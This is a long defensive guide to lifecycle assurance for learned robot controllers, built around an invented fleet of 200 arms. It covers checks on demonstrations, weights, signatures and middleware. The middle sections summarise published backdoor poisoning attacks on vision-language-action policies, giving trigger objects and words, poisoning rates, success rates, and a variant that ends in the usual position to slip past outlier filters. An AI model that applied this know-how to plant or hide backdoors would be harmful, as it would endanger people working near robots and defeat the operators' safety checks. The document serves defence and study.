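# Lifecycle assurance for learned robot controllers: verifying training data, model weights, updates and middleware

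## What has to be verified in a learned robot controller

A learned robot controller is software that moves a robot using a model trained on examples, whereas older controllers follow instructions an engineer wrote. The model, called a policy, takes in camera images, joint readings and often a written instruction, and outputs movements. The robot's behaviour depends on recordings of people operating robots, the model's weights (numbers computed from those recordings), the robot's firmware and the middleware that carries messages between its programs. Someone who alters any of these can change how the robot moves.

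Lifecycle assurance means checking each of these parts, from the first recording to daily operation, and keeping evidence of the results. The parts need checking together because they depend on one another. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and similar systems from research to decommissioning, describes how an error at an early stage changes the inputs to later stages. The stakes also differ from those of a chatbot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, puts irreversible physical consequences first among the problems specific to these machines.

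### An invented fleet

The worked numbers are for an invented fleet of 200 robot arms. Each arm does 300 tasks a day, so the fleet does 60,000. Every arm runs the same policy, an open model with 7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned (trained further for a particular job) on 2,000 demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of what the robot's sensors registered and how it moved, usually while a person steered it. An outside contractor recorded 500 of the demonstrations.

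Five parties are involved in this fleet. The operator owns the arms and runs the site. The integrator fine-tunes the policy and installs the system. The robot maker supplies the arms and their firmware, the model publisher released the open model, and the data contractor sold the 500 demonstrations.

Fleet size matters because a large fleet encounters even rare faults often. A fault that occurs in one task in 10,000 would appear about six times a day across the fleet. A test campaign of 1,000 rollouts (complete attempts at a task) would probably miss it, and the fleet performs that many tasks in 24 minutes.

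### From the motor back to the recordings

When one of the arms grips a part and lifts it, each drive receives a motor command just before the joints turn. This command is a number that sets how far or how hard to turn. The robot maker controls the firmware, the software stored in the arm's own electronics, which produces the command.

The firmware acts on a message from another program. The middleware that carries this message is most often ROS 2, an open-source collection of robot software, running over DDS, a standard for exchanging data between programs. Programs publish messages on named channels called topics, and other programs subscribe to them. The integrator decides which programs may use which topics, and the operator usually runs the underlying network. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers (physical parts, middleware, decision-making,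 and cloud and data) and places these topics at the boundary between the middleware and the decision-making layer. A false message there can move the arm even if the policy is sound.

In the fleet, the honest message carries the output of a vision-language-action model (VLA). Engineers make a VLA by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it further to output robot actions. *RT-2* (2023) is an early description of this method. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents a real open model of the same size as the fleet's. The model takes one camera image and one instruction and returns seven numbers. Six give the change in the gripper's position and orientation, and the seventh gives its opening.

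The language model inside OpenVLA can only output tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Its developers therefore divided the range of each of the seven numbers, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 equal bins and replaced the 256 least used tokens with these bins. If the range for sideways movement were −2 to +2 centimetres per step, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. The software needs the same ranges to turn tokens back into movement, so the small table that stores them should also be verified. With the wrong table, the arm would make every movement at the wrong scale, even if every weight in the model were intact.

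OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that this kind of model produces 3 to 5 actions a second, while high-frequency control runs at 25 to 50 or more. One remedy is the action chunk, a series of future movements that the policy predicts at once. *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) contrasts models that output one token after another with newer designs, such as π0, that generate a whole chunk in parallel. Chunks make motion smoother, but they make a bad output more harmful. At 25 steps a second, a 25-step chunk commits the arm to one second of motion unless something outside the policy stops it.

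The policy's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is the file or set of files that stores them. The OpenVLA policy occupies 15 gigabytes of graphics memory. The fleet's integrator produces the checkpoint by fine-tuning a base model on demonstrations, using particular training code and settings. Changing any of these produces a different checkpoint.

The base model comes from a publisher the integrator may never have met. OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 demonstrations from a public collection. If the fleet's base model had the same history, the integrator's own 2,000 demonstrations would make up about 0.2 percent of all the robot data behind the final checkpoint. OpenVLA also contains three older models, the image models SigLIP and DINOv2 and the language model Llama 2. Their developers released the weights but not the training data or the code,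 so the integrator can't trace the checkpoint's history any further, however careful its own records are. Google (2023) makes the general point about downloaded models: "Using an ML model means trusting every part of it".

The demonstrations are the last thing to verify. They are expensive to record, and *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) connects that cost with the rise of firms that sell teleoperation data, which are recordings of people steering robots by remote control. OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned it on only 10 to 150 demonstrations per task, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). At 150 per task, the fleet's 2,000 demonstrations would cover 13 tasks, and the contractor's 500 could be the only recordings of three of them.

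A real installation has more parts than this single chain. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) lists adapters (small add-on sets of weights), maps, simulators and safety monitors among a robot's supply-chain dependencies, along with pretrained models and firmware. Teams can easily overlook the simulator and the safety monitor because they see both as tools for checking the robot, but a tampered simulator would let a bad policy pass.

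### Why reading the code is not enough

For decades, robots followed explicit programs. Yang and colleagues describe a first generation that replayed fixed motions and a second that used if-then rules to respond to sensor readings. With either kind, an engineer can open the program, find the line that limits the arm's speed and look up who last changed it.

A learned policy has no line of code that tells the robot to slow down near people. If the model has learned to do so, that behavior is spread across billions of weights, none of which means anything on its own. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) calls these arrays of numbers opaque and adds that the record of how a model was produced is often incomplete or impossible to verify. For ordinary software, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its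 way from author to user, advises tracing every program back to its source because "Code is static and analyzable". Weights are static too, but an engineer cannot tell what the robot will do by reading them.

A learned controller can also change without any change in its code. If the integrator adds 200 demonstrations and fine-tunes again, the arm may approach the part from the other side, even though the program that loads the checkpoint and sends the messages is identical. Comparing code versions would not reveal this change, so the change control that software teams apply to code has to extend to datasets and checkpoints. It must still cover code, because a model download often contains programs as well as weights, and Tan and colleagues warn that merely loading such a download can run malicious code.

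Opacity does the most harm when someone wants to hide behaviour in a model. Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and it appears only in the presence of a trigger. The trigger may be an object, an image pattern, a phrase or a pose of the robot. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a trigger word in the instruction sent an arm to one fixed position instead of to its target, a Lego brick. Rathbun and colleagues give two criteria for a backdoored policy. Its behaviour must shift toward the attacker's objective when the robot observes the trigger, and it must do what it was meant to do when the trigger is absent. They measure the second criterion by the gap in expected reward between the backdoored policy and a clean one on ordinary observations, which the attacker tries to minimise.

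That second criterion limits what acceptance tests can show, because a test that counts completed tasks under ordinary conditions measures almost exactly what the attacker has tried to keep unchanged. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 attack records and 61 defence records, concludes that good performance on clean tasks does not establish trustworthiness. Such tests are still worth running because they catch clumsy attacks and honest mistakes, but they cannot rule out a well-made backdoor.

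### Authenticity and acceptability

A file's authenticity is easy to confuse with its acceptability. A file is authentic if it is the one someone approved, which is a yes-or-no question. Whether it behaves acceptably is a matter of degree and depends on the use. A policy that is good enough for an arm inside a cage may not be good enough for one working beside a person.

Cryptography works well for verifying authenticity. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if a single bit of the file changes. A digital signature ties that digest to whoever holds a particular key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign models this way. The training system obtains a short-lived certificate, tied to the identity of the developer or the training job, and signs the finished model with it. A user who checks the signature learns who signed the model and that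 nobody has altered it since.

A valid signature does not show whether the model is any good. In the SolarWinds attack, attackers broke into the software supplier's build system, and the backdoored libraries went out under a valid certificate. The security firm HiddenLayer attributes the months of delay in finding them partly to that signature. The same thing could happen in the invented fleet without a break-in. The contractor delivers 500 demonstrations, a few of them altered, and the integrator fine-tunes the model on them, runs the usual tests and signs the checkpoint. Every arm then verifies the signature correctly and loads the approved checkpoint with the backdoor inside. Google (2025) holds that signing could prevent most of the compromises it maps along a model's supply chain. That may well be right for tampering after signing, but a file altered before signing still passes verification.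 SLSA's documentation acknowledges that the framework likewise does not address organisations that produce malicious software on purpose.

A file can also fail a digest check even though it behaves much like the original. OpenVLA reports that its weights can be stored at lower precision, to save memory, without hurting performance on real robots. The lower-precision copy has a different digest, so an arm that checks digests will reject it, as it should, because nobody approved that copy.

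Authenticity and acceptability are each worth little without the other. If the integrator tests a checkpoint on Tuesday, the results apply only to that checkpoint, and only a digest can show that the file running on arm 137 in March is the same one. SLSA makes this argument for ordinary programs, where code is tracked from source to delivery so that an earlier review still applies to what the customer runs. A matching digest cannot show that the checkpoint is acceptable, so the integrator still has to test it.

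### Attackers to plan for

Five attackers cover most of the tampering that an assurance programme can hope to prevent or find.

A data poisoner alters demonstrations before training, and may be the contractor, a disloyal employee of the contractor or someone who has broken into its storage. The publisher of a tampered base model releases a useful open checkpoint that contains a backdoor. Vassilev, in slides on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that open models make this kind of attack possible. An insider at the integrator has legitimate access to data, training code or releases. SLSA cites a precedent from ordinary software, in which a contractor for the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap used his access to the code to redirect money to himself.

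An attacker who steals signing keys can make a substitute file look approved but still needs a way to deliver it. The closest example SLSA lists is Codecov, where an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the location from which customers downloaded the real one. Finally, someone within radio or network range may attack the robot directly. VicOne's *Defending the Robotic Brain* describes a Bluetooth attack, disclosed in September 2025, that could spread from one walking robot to another.

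In the table, "direct" means that the attacker can alter something at that stage, and "inherited" means that an earlier alteration carries over to that stage without further effort by the attacker.

| Attacker | Collecting demonstrations | Obtaining the base model | Fine-tuning and release | Delivering updates | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner of data | Direct | No reach | Inherited | Inherited | Inherited; acts when the trigger appears |
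| Publisher of a tampered base model | No reach | Direct | Inherited, if it survives fine-tuning | Inherited | Inherited; acts when the trigger appears |
| Insider at the integrator | Direct | Direct, by swapping the download | Direct | Direct | Direct, with access to the robots |
| Thief of signing keys | With the contractor's key | With the publisher's key | With the integrator's key | With the integrator's or robot maker's key | Inherited |
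| Someone in radio or network range | Only if robot logs become training data | No reach | No reach | Direct, if the update channel is weak | Direct |

The two attackers who never touch a robot can affect the most later stages, because the integrator's own release process passes their tampering along. Liu and colleagues classify each attack by the first trust boundary it crosses, so a backdoor planted in training counts as a supply-chain attack even when its trigger arrives years later through the camera. Defenders can use this rule to identify where prevention was possible, which is often far from where the damage occurs.

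The table omits a large class of attacks, those made through the robot's sensors. Someone who holds a printed pattern in front of the camera does not alter any dataset, weight, update or message, so checking those parts will not reveal the attack. Half of Liu and colleagues' attack records (29 of 58) involve perception and sensors, while they describe middleware and networking as comparatively underexplored. They caution that such counts reflect researchers' attention rather than the likelihood of an attack, so the scarcity of research on middleware is no reason to expect few attacks there.

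### VicOne's call for end-to-end assurance

VicOne, the security firm that recounted the Bluetooth attack, argues in the same undated article for "end-to-end assurance" of robot AI. It says robot makers should first check training data and model weights for hidden backdoors, then validate firmware and over-the-air updates cryptographically. They should segment and authenticate middleware, so that each component can reach only what it needs and must prove its identity. VicOne also wants language-level safety rules tied to mechanisms that inhibit motion, along with adversarial testing and runtime monitoring. The Robot Report published a version of this argument, *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance*, on 1 September 2026, labelled "Sponsored content by VicOne".

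VicOne sells what it recommends, and its *Secure Robots Before Deployment and in Operation* advertises Radeis for analysis and simulated attacks before deployment and Rthena for monitoring in operation. VicOne's two articles differ over a backdoor study that both cite. In the undated article, the compromised robot executes a predefined malicious sequence, while in the sponsored one it only deviates from its trajectory. The original experiments are a better source for what an attack achieved.

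Liu and colleagues, who work at a university, call for much the same programme as VicOne does for models: provenance for data, integrity checks on weights and adapters, searches for triggers, and tests of whether a backdoor persists through fine-tuning. The weakness in VicOne's version is that it lists the search for backdoors alongside the validation of updates, as if both were the same kind of check. Validating an update means checking a signature against a key, which gives a definite answer. No such check exists for backdoors in weights, and Tan and colleagues state that static analysis alone cannot fully detect a subtle one.

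## Vetting demonstrations before training

No check can prove that a finished checkpoint is free of backdoors, so the integrator should look for poisoned demonstrations before training, while people can still watch them. In a workable procedure, the integrator accepts recordings only from identified collectors, freezes each delivery, screens every episode automatically, has people review a sample, quarantines anything doubtful and keeps a trusted subset for later comparison. How much these steps catch depends on how the poisoning works.

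### How poisoned demonstrations create a backdoor

Policies usually learn from demonstrations by behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy's weights until it outputs the action the demonstrator took for each recorded observation. Any regularity that improves this prediction lowers the training error, so the policy tends to pick it up. Suppose a red mug stands on the table only in episodes where the arm drops the part. The mug then perfectly predicts a drop, so the policy learns to drop parts when the mug is in view. It learns from the other episodes to do the job properly when the mug is absent.

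There are two ways to alter the actions, as the attacker did in that example. Someone can edit the action values in a finished recording, but then the commands no longer match the motion the sensors recorded. Or an operator can steer the arm through the wrong motion during recording, which leaves all the data in the file consistent.

Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct, where the label is the right answer in a training example (here, the action). The attacker adds the trigger only to moments when the demonstrator was already doing what the attacker wants, such as speeding up on a clear stretch, so a reviewer who watches the episode sees a competent demonstration. The policy learns to associate the trigger with speeding up, and later speeds up where it shouldn't when the trigger appears.

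Watching the video may not reveal the trigger either. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a particular state of the robot, so the video contains no odd object to notice.

### Experiments in simulation

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested clean-label poisoning in Car Racing, a simulated driving game with small images and five possible actions. They put a 3-by-3-pixel red square in the corner of 5 percent of the frames in which the demonstrator pressed the accelerator, or 2.31 percent of all frames. The square covered about a thousandth of each image. The resulting policies chose the accelerator on 96 percent of images with the square, against 31 percent in the comparison without the square. Their average driving score was 839, against 841 without poisoning, a difference that chance could explain.

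The harm depended on when the attacker showed the square. With the square limited to 100 steps of a drive, showing it at random times lowered the average score from 833 to 795, while showing it when the policy was nearly certain of some other action lowered the average to about −4,700. Even a tester who knows the trigger could therefore underestimate the danger by presenting it at random times.

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes GoBA, an attack that uses ordinary objects as triggers. It was tested on simulated robot arms in LIBERO, a benchmark with 50 demonstrations for each task. Operators recorded extra episodes in which the arm ignored its instruction, picked up a box with a toxic warning label and set it down on the right. These episodes made up 10 percent of the training data. With the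 box in view, poisoned π0 policies completed the attacker's whole task in 97.0 percent of trials and poisoned OpenVLA policies in 58.4 percent. In almost all trials with the box, the arm failed its instructed task. Without the box, π0 performed about as well as before, and OpenVLA did 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points better.

The trigger need not be conspicuous. A packet of cookies also worked, even when the experimenters shrank it to a thousandth of its volume.

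GoBA weakened as the poisoning rate fell. In a separate test on OpenVLA, the attacker's task succeeded in 84.9 percent of trials at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, 66.5 percent at 2 percent and 22.9 percent at 1 percent. The last drop occurred because the trigger worked only in tasks with a poisoned episode. Each task had one at the 2 percent rate, but only half did at 1 percent. The integrator should therefore calculate the poisoning rate for each task. Five poisoned episodes would be 0.25 percent of the fleet's 2,000 demonstrations, but 3.3 percent of a task's 150 recordings if all five belonged to that task.

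*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger results at 1 percent, but it assumes an attacker who controls the training as well as some of the data. This attacker adjusts the trigger's appearance to suit the model and trains the backdoor through a separate set of adapter weights. Across four models in LIBERO, the attacker's task succeeded in an average of 78.2 percent of triggered trials. Under the same conditions, GoBA, which only adds data, succeeded in between 7.7 and 17.2 percent, depending on the model. The 78.2 percent figure is therefore more relevant to attacks by a dishonest publisher or an insider than to attacks by the data contractor.

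That is only partly reassuring, because at the same 1 percent, GoBA made OpenVLA fail its instructed task in 94.2 percent of triggered trials, whereas a clean policy failed 32.3 percent of the time with the trigger object present. A contractor therefore needs far less poisoned data to stop the line than to steer the arm. Much of the gain that Huang and colleagues report also came from adjusting the trigger. On one suite, their full training method reached 86.4 percent with the adjusted trigger but only 20.4 percent with an unadjusted one. Adjusting the trigger requires access to the model's weights, and the fleet's base model is public. They did not test a contractor who knows which base model the fleet uses, but the integrator has no reason to disclose it.

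### Trials on real arms

Physical trials are fewer and much smaller. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, to sort screws and put items on a tray. The team altered five episodes, a poisoning rate of 0.1, so that the arm dropped the part mid-lift whenever a common workshop object was in view. *!Imperio, smolVLA* used an inexpensive SO-101 arm and a trigger word. Huang and colleagues repeated their attack on an AgileX PiPER arm, with an extra cup as the trigger.

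| Trial | Poisoned episodes | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, two arms, two tasks | 5 (rate 0.1) | Attack worked in 8 to 10 of 10 rollouts per arm and task, 36 of 40 in all | Task done in 8 to 10 of 10, 37 of 40 in all |
| *!Imperio, smolVLA*, one task | 1 added to 320 | Task done in 6 of 90 | Task done in about half of 30 |
| *!Imperio, smolVLA*, one task | 3 added to 320 | Task done in 0 of 90 | Task done in about half of 30 |
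| Huang and colleagues, four tasks | 2 added to 200 for each task | Attacker's task done in 46 of 80; instructed task failed in 72 of 80 | Task done in 48 of 80 |

Ten rollouts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 56 percent to nearly 100. Zhang and colleagues call their study preliminary, and they give no result for a policy trained only on clean data, so it is unclear whether the poisoning worsened the policy's performance in ordinary work. The attack is plausible on a factory floor. Dropping a part stays within the arm's limits on joints, speed and force, so a safety filter that enforces only those limits would not stop it.

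The trigger word in *!Imperio, smolVLA* lowered the success rate even without poisoning. A policy trained on clean data completed only 25 of 90 trials (28 percent) when the word appeared in its instruction. The effect of one poisoned episode is therefore the drop from 28 percent to 7. Measuring from the usual 50 percent overstates it by including the effect of the word itself.

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a fifth arm, a real Franka. They poisoned 4 percent of the demonstrations, using an object and a phrase together as the trigger, and the arm carried out the attacker's sequence of actions half the time. In simulation, the attack success rate averaged 58.4 percent over three models but ranged from 10 to 100 percent between sets of tasks. Together, the trials show that a few poisoned episodes can plant a backdoor in a physical robot, but they are too small and too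 varied to establish a poisoning rate below which a dataset is safe.

### Accepting and freezing a delivery

The contractor should deliver each episode with the time, the arm, the workstation and the name of the person who recorded it. A company name is not enough, because Zhou and colleagues point out that any individual involved in collecting the data could carry out the attack they describe. A name doesn't show that the person is honest, but if one episode turns out to be bad, it lets the integrator find everything else that person recorded.

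Public collections offer much less control. The community collection for LeRobot, an open library for robot learning, contained 481 datasets and 22,900 episodes. *!Imperio, smolVLA* estimates that poisoning 1 percent of it would take about 230 episodes, which an attacker could make from existing recordings. However, nobody has shown that the effect holds at that scale.

The contract should also require the raw recordings, including the commands, measured joint positions, logged gripper positions and every camera view, because screening works largely by comparing these with one another. If a contractor delivers only one cropped video and a list of actions, the integrator has little to compare. *IMBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, stores four camera views of each episode at 25 frames a second.

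Next, before anyone cleans the data, the integrator freezes the delivery by storing it where nobody can overwrite it and recording a digest of every file. Cleaning changes the data. *UniWAM* (2026), a paper on a robot model and the preparation of its training data, describes rotating some datasets into a common coordinate system and removing black, blurred or frozen frames. The integrator therefore treats the cleaned copy as a new version with its own digests and keeps the original unchanged. Without freezing, an insider could slip in five episodes between the review and the training run.

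### Automatic screening

Very few researchers have tested screening on deliberately poisoned robot demonstrations. The clearest test is in an appendix by Zhou and colleagues, and it covers one method in simulation. Most of the other methods were built to find faulty or unhelpful data, so their value against an attacker is largely inferred.

One method compares the recorded actions with the recorded motion. The *UniWAM* procedure smooths both series and shifts one in time to find the delay at which they match best. If the actions are small increments, as in OpenVLA, the procedure first adds them up into positions. Another check calculates the gripper's position from the joint angles and the arm's geometry (forward kinematics) and compares it with the logged position. If the calculated height above the table is 40 centimetres and the logged height is 25, one of the records is wrong.

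This comparison would probably catch the poisoned episodes in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, where the observation stays frozen for the whole episode while the actions command a fixed pose. It would miss GoBA, because operators really performed those motions, and clean-label poisoning, which leaves the actions unchanged. Replaying every recording on an arm would also miss both, and Zhou and colleagues dismissed that approach as too laborious.

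A second check, comparing the actions with the instruction, is better suited to GoBA. If the instruction is to put a bracket in the tray and the arm picks up a roll of tape, the episode is suspect regardless of the joint readings. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) formalises this task for datasets in which most labels are correct. It combines several kinds of evidence because a blocked camera or faulty sensor can make any one of them unreliable. The paper describes such auditing of existing datasets as under-explored. A simpler check is to list the distinct written instructions. The contractor's 500 episodes should contain only a handful, so a reviewer could spot an added trigger word in seconds. Neither check reveals clean-label poisoning, or an episode in which the arm does the right job with dangerous force.

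Outlier detection looks for episodes that differ from the rest. Zhou and colleagues noticed that their poisoned episodes often ended with the gripper in an unusual place, so they tried two filters. One rejected episodes that ended too far from the expected position. The other grouped the end positions with K-means, a clustering algorithm, and rejected the smaller group. When the attacker's task ended in a new place, K-means and a well-chosen distance limit both separated poisoned from clean episodes perfectly. A distance limit twice as large let all the poisoned episodes through.

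The filters failed when the arm picked up the attacker's object but put it in the usual basket. K-means then scored 82.5 percent accuracy, the same as a filter that passes every episode. The published percentages fit a test of 47 clean and 10 poisoned episodes, so passing all 57 would be correct for 47 of them, or 82.5 percent. (The columns for the two kinds of error appear to be swapped, because the accuracies add up only with the columns exchanged.) The strictest distance limit caught 6 of the 10 poisoned episodes but also rejected 20 of the 47 clean ones. At that rate, the integrator would discard about 210 of the contractor's good episodes.

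Evading the filters barely lowered the attack's success rate. The version that ended in the usual basket succeeded in 60.1 percent of triggered trials, compared with 62.3 percent for the version that the filters caught. An outlier filter takes few resources and is worth running, but an attacker who expects one can easily get past it.

Data attribution works from the trained policy back to the recordings. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The obvious way is to remove one episode, retrain and measure the difference, which for the fleet would mean 2,000 training runs. Influence functions, which *TUCO* (2026) applies to simulated demonstrations, estimate the answer without retraining. Suppose training gave one example z slightly more weight. The model's weights would settle at slightly different values, and some measured quantity f, such as a test score,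 would change. The influence of z is the rate of that change:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ is the trained weights, ℓ(z, θ) is the training error on z, and ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of change as the weights vary. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the overall training error, which describes how sharply that error curves in each direction. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. For 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods must approximate it.

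*CUPID* (2025) describes a further difficulty with robots, a mismatch of objectives. Training grades a policy on single predictions, but users judge it on whole attempts, in which success depends on many predictions in a row. *ATHENA* (2026) therefore scores each demonstration for the π0 model through a set of rollouts, counting a success as +1 and a failure as −1. This method can miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in those rollouts, because the poisoned demonstrations then have little to do with any failure and their scores may look ordinary. Attribution should be more useful after an incident, when the integrator has a record of the bad behaviour and can rank all 2,000 demonstrations by their influence on it.

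The integrator can also compare policies trained with and without one supplier's data. For the fleet, that means training one policy on all 2,000 demonstrations and another on the 1,500 from other sources. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes similar comparisons in simulation, though it studies how to remove the effect of bad data from a trained model. In one set-up, it contaminates 206 clean episodes with 80 mirror-image ones, and trains three policies on the full set and five on the clean set, each from a different random start. The fleet's integrator would also need several runs on each dataset, because policies trained on identical data can differ, and with only one pair the integrator could mistake chance variation for sabotage.

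Success rates alone would still reveal little, because all the policies in *!Imperio, smolVLA* completed about half their tasks without the trigger word, whether or not their data contained poison. A better test is to show both policies objects that appear only in the contractor's footage and check whether their actions differ. Nobody appears to have tried this on robot data, and it would miss a trigger that is a pose or a faint pattern. It also doesn't work for tasks that only the contractor recorded, since the second policy never learned them.

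If the integrator uses delivered demonstrations to generate more data, the synthetic episodes need screening as well as the delivery. Developers use world models, which predict or generate what a robot's cameras would show, to turn a few recordings into many synthetic ones. Rathbun and colleagues altered only the video frames of safe-looking demonstrations, by amounts meant to be invisible, so that a world model would produce dangerous episodes from them. They used this method to create a working backdoor in a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), but gave only a proof of concept for VLAs.

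*PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent produces robot training data. Automatic checks confirm, among other things, that each generated video contains the right objects and no extra ones. A separate AI reviewer then compares the video with real reference images and the simulated state, and only episodes that it accepts enter the dataset.

### How many episodes to review

Rathbun and colleagues consider dangerous trajectories inserted directly into a dataset trivial to detect by inspection, but this is true only if a person opens the right episode and recognises what is wrong.

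Suppose 5 of the contractor's 500 episodes are poisoned and the integrator reviews 100 at random. The chance that all five escape the sample is

(400/500) × (399/499) × (398/498) × (397/497) × (396/496) ≈ 0.33

so the sample includes at least one with a probability of 67 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes 225 episodes, nearly half the delivery. With three poisoned episodes, the number that disabled the arm in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, a sample of 100 would include one only 49 percent of the time. With a single poisoned episode, the figure is 20 percent.

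These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every poisoned episode they see. If they recognise each one only half the time, 67 percent falls to about 41 percent. Even 41 percent may be too high, because the calculation is valid only if each recognition is independent of the others. Five episodes by the same attacker probably share one trick, and a reviewer who doesn't recognise the trick will miss all five. If there is an even chance that the reviewer recognises it, the probability of finding any poisoned episode in the sample is about 34 percent, and reviewing all 500 episodes raises it only to 50 percent.

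The integrator should review every episode in a delivery of 500. *!Imperio, smolVLA* uses recordings of 15 seconds each, and at that length 500 episodes come to just over two hours of video per camera. The integrator should sample only from collections too large to watch, such as the 970,000 demonstrations used to train OpenVLA. It should freeze the delivery before drawing the sample, so that the contractor cannot know which episodes people will watch.

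The reviewers' recognition rate matters more than the sample size, and the integrator can measure it. *PyRUA-DataFarm* calibrates its automatic checks on deliberately corrupted copies of a good episode, with objects deleted or duplicated, events shifted in time, camera views swapped or colours changed. The system relies on a check only after that check has caught the kind of corruption it is meant to detect. The integrator could test human reviewers in the same way by mixing 20 altered episodes into the review queue, counting how many the reviewers report, and removing all 20 before training. Twenty episodes give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 10, their true rate could lie anywhere between about 27 and 73 percent. The test also measures only how well reviewers recognise the defects someone thought to plant, and a new kind of trigger may be harder to see.

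In *IMBench*, software flags suspicious episodes for human annotators to accept or reject. To help them decide, it shows them when the anomalies occurred, plots of the sensor signals and closely spaced video frames. This uses the annotators' time well, but if they see only flagged episodes, they cannot catch problems the software missed. The review queue should also include some unflagged episodes chosen at random.

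### Quarantine and the trusted subset

A doubtful episode should be quarantined in storage that the training software cannot read. Deleting it would destroy evidence, and training on it during the investigation would be hard to undo. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned policy on clean data, most of the backdoor survived. Only someone who did not record the episode should release it from quarantine, and they should write down the reason.

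Most quarantined episodes will contain innocent faults, such as a wrong instruction or a stuck camera, which the integrator can correct or exclude. If an episode was deliberately poisoned, the integrator should hold everything from the same person and session, and keep all 500 episodes in the delivery out of training until it knows how the alteration happened. One poisoned episode in a random sample of 100 suggests about five in the whole delivery, and removing only the one found would leave enough to plant a backdoor. Holding the delivery may leave the fleet without data for three of its tasks, which is a good reason to have more than one supplier for each task.

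The trusted subset consists of episodes that the integrator's own staff recorded under supervision, on equipment they had checked, and that more than one person reviewed in full. Twenty episodes for each of the fleet's 13 tasks would make 260. Sixty of these would be new recordings for the three tasks whose demonstrations may otherwise come only from the contractor. The people who edit the training set should not have permission to change the trusted episodes.

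These episodes tell the integrator what normal end positions and timings look like, so an outlier filter doesn't have to learn them from the suspect data. They also provide clean material for training a comparison policy. However, accurate predictions on these episodes do not show that a policy is unpoisoned. *!Imperio, smolVLA* held back 80 clean episodes, and the poisoned policies predicted the actions in them about as accurately as the unpoisoned one did. The trusted subset also supplies known-good inputs for examining the base model, which may contain a backdoor that vetting demonstrations could not reveal.

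## Examining model weights for backdoors

The fleet's integrator has downloaded the open checkpoint it wants to use as its base model. Before fine-tuning, the integrator must decide whether to reject the checkpoint, scan it for a backdoor, try to clean it, or train from a base model whose history it knows.

| Option | Access it needs | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the checkpoint | The publisher's identity and record | Removes the risk from this publisher | The integrator still needs a base model, and the next one raises the same question |
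| Scan it | Weights, clean inputs and, for some methods, a trusted copy of the model | Can produce evidence of a backdoor | Finding nothing proves little |
| Clean it | Weights, clean demonstrations and training hardware; the best result so far also needed the trigger | Keeps a useful model in service | May leave the backdoor in place or ruin the policy |
| Train from a base with known history | Training data, code and hardware, or records that someone else can verify | Narrows down who could have tampered | Expensive, and the history may stop at an older model |

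The published tests support the first and last options more than the middle two. A scan can give the integrator a reason to reject a checkpoint, but finding nothing is weak evidence for accepting it.

The tester's access to the model determines which scans are possible. In black-box testing, the tester gives the model inputs and watches its outputs. In white-box testing, the tester also examines the weights and the numbers the model computes internally. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on the most advanced AI models, considers black-box tests unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors. It says white-box methods often find what black-box tests miss, but warns that attackers could design backdoors to evade white-box methods too. The fleet's open checkpoint allows both kinds of testing. An integrator that rents a policy through a vendor's online interface can do only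 black-box tests.

One advantage of black-box testing is that a strong backdoor is obvious once the trigger is in view. Suppose a policy normally completes 95 percent of its tasks, but only 5 percent when the trigger is present. The integrator could run three rollouts with each of 200 everyday objects, which would take one arm two days at 300 tasks a day. If one of the objects was the trigger, the policy would fail all three of its rollouts 86 percent of the time. Some harmless objects would also be flagged. At the 32.3 percent failure rate that Huang and colleagues found for a clean policy, about 7 of the 200 objects would have three failures by chance, and the integrator could retest those in an afternoon. But the integrator cannot list every phrase, pose and combination of objects that might be a trigger, so black-box testing cannot show that a model has no backdoor.

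### Fine-tuning as cleaning

An integrator that accepts a downloaded model will then fine-tune it, but experiments with two attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE, show that fine-tuning on clean demonstrations may not remove a backdoor.

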